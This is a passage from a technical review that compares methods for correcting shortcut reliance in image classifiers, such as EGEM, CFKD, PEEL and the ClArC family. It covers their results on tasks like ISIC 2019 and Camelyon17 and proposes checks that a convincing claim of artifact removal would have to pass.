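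### Pruning what trusted data do not use

ClArC can correct only for artifacts that somebody has found. Linhardt and colleagues consider a user who receives a trained network without its training data. The user tests it on clean images and finds that both the predictions and the explanations are correct. The network may still rely on an artifact, which the test would miss because none of these images contains it.

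Their method, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), weakens the parts of the network that the trusted images hardly use. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each neuron by

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda},$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the trusted images and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron with an average squared activation of 9 keeps 90% of its activation, and one with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1%. If only watermarks activate the second neuron, this almost eliminates their effect without anyone having seen one.

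A neuron may respond to both watermarks and valid features, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, finds the main directions along which the trusted activations vary and weakens the directions with little variation. This resembles P-ClArC, but it keeps the directions the user has tested instead of removing one the user knows is bad.

Linhardt and colleagues used up to 700 correctly classified clean images per class. In one test, a small mark in the corner of MNIST digits lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy by about 30%. After either form of pruning, the mark had virtually no effect on its accuracy. No method completely removed the effect of the coloured patches in ISIC 2019. PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on images with pasted patches by more than ten points without lowering accuracy on clean images. Ordinary retraining on clean images raised accuracy on clean images but left accuracy on the patched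 ones virtually unchanged.

Pruning can only reduce a network's sensitivity, so it cannot teach the network a new shortcut. But it also weakens valid features that are rare in the trusted images, which could include a sign of melanoma. An artifact that uses the same directions as ordinary skin features may survive. The user also has to choose the pruning strength without seeing the artifact. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest pruning that lowers clean accuracy by no more than 1% to 5%.

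They did not compare the method with ClArC experimentally. In their setting, the user has found no artifact, so ClArC would leave the network unchanged, and they treat it as equivalent to the uncorrected network. This is reasonable for unknown artifacts, but it doesn't show which method would work better for the band-aids once somebody has found them.

### Adding the missing examples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, creates the examples that the training data lack. Anders, the first author of the original ClArC paper, contributed to the first CFKD paper, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Bender and colleagues developed the method further in 2025.

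CFKD starts by making a small change to an image that flips the network's decision. For example, it might add a band-aid to an image of a melanoma, after which the network predicts "mole". A teacher, who can be a human expert, compares the two images and sees that the lesion has not changed. CFKD then adds the altered image to the training data, correctly labeled "melanoma", and retrains the network. This gives the network an example of a melanoma with a band-aid, the group that was missing from the training data. Nobody has to know about the band-aids in advance, because people can see from the altered images what the network uses.

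Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and artifact. "Square" is a synthetic task about the brightness of a square. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect cancer.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
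| Square, background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, copyright tag | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles, size | 65.9 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, and RR-ClArC did best on Camelyon17. The researchers think CFKD was at a disadvantage because the ClArC methods received perfect group labels. But in most experiments, CFKD's teacher was a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. An analyst trying to remove a real shortcut would rarely have such a teacher. On the Square task, with a weaker correlation, a human teacher also improved the network, though less than the trained one did. With a teacher that gave random answers, the network performed no better than chance.

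The method also depends on a good image generator. On Camelyon17, three other generators left accuracy between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than without correction. The method's clearest advantage is that it still works when every training image follows the shortcut, a case where RR-ClArC is not applicable.

These averages don't show how much reliance is left, because some of the remaining errors in the smiling task could come from the copyright tag and others from the difficulty of learning to recognise smiles from 1,000 images. The altered images are more informative. Before the correction, the change that flipped the decision affected the copyright tag, and afterwards it affected the facial expression. Bender and colleagues present only a few such examples, but running the same check on a large sample could be a good test of any correction, including ClArC.

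Alavi proposes a related method, PEEL, which edits suspected shortcuts and trains the network to give the same answer before and after each edit. On UrbanCars, PEEL raised accuracy in the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact edits, but a version with automatically generated edits reached only 72.0%. Many of the generated edits failed to change the shortcut. Alavi did not compare PEEL with ClArC.

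The PEEL experiments also show a risk for A-ClArC. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in a network that had learned to ignore only the background. Pasting a band-aid over a melanoma is a milder error of the same kind, because it hides the evidence for the label without changing the label.

### How the ClArC researchers respond

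The ClArC researchers mainly address undetected and remaining shortcuts by repeating the correction. The loop in *Reveal to Revise* gives the analyst a chance to notice a shortcut that has become more important. This helps with the fourth claim, but SpRAy can miss an artifact that the network uses.

Better directions, such as signal-CAVs and orthogonal CAVs, narrow the gap between the first claim and the second, but neither solves the problem of artifacts that shift activations differently from image to image.

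RR-ClArC's direct penalty produced the group's best results in convolutional networks. But it enforces only the first claim, and only near the training samples, so its success on poisoned images still depends on the CAV.

Anders and colleagues claim less for P-ClArC. They see its main strength as providing a fairer estimate of how well a model generalises, because the artifact no longer inflates the test score. This use doesn't require the model to improve, but the estimate will be wrong if the projection misses the real artifact or alters valid features.

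### What a strong claim would have to pass

A convincing test of removal would need to combine several checks, because each of the usual measures can miss something.

- The developer fixes the model, the CAV and all settings before seeing the test images. Someone else chooses the versions of the artifact, including some that differ from those in the training data.
- The test uses pairs of images that differ only in the artifact, in every class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) builds such pairs from UrbanCars by replacing the background while keeping the car and the other object exactly the same. For band-aids, a doctor could photograph the same lesion with and without one, which would also capture the shadow.
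- A neutral patch of the same size and position provides a control for covered evidence.
- The tester reports how much the scores change in individual images as well as how many predictions flip. An average alone could hide effects that cancel.
- The test covers every combination of the known artifacts and reports the worst group. With three artifacts, each class has eight combinations.
- A search for small changes that flip the decision looks for traces and shortcuts that nobody has listed.
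- Clean accuracy stays close to its original level, because a model that always gives the same answer would also ignore the artifact.

The number of pairs limits what such a test can establish. If none of 300 independent pairs changes class, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Alavi offers a more formal guarantee, an upper limit on the error rate that accounts for faulty edits. In the bird experiment, this limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The guarantee applies only to images that the chosen edits can produce, so it doesn't cover unknown shortcuts.

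Analyzing the training data alone cannot prove the fourth claim. As Alavi notes, two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will remain reliable elsewhere. A developer would need images from other sources, such as hospitals with different cameras, rulers and band-aids. Even then, the results could support only a limited claim, such as that these artifacts change the diagnosis in fewer than 1% of cases at the tested hospitals.
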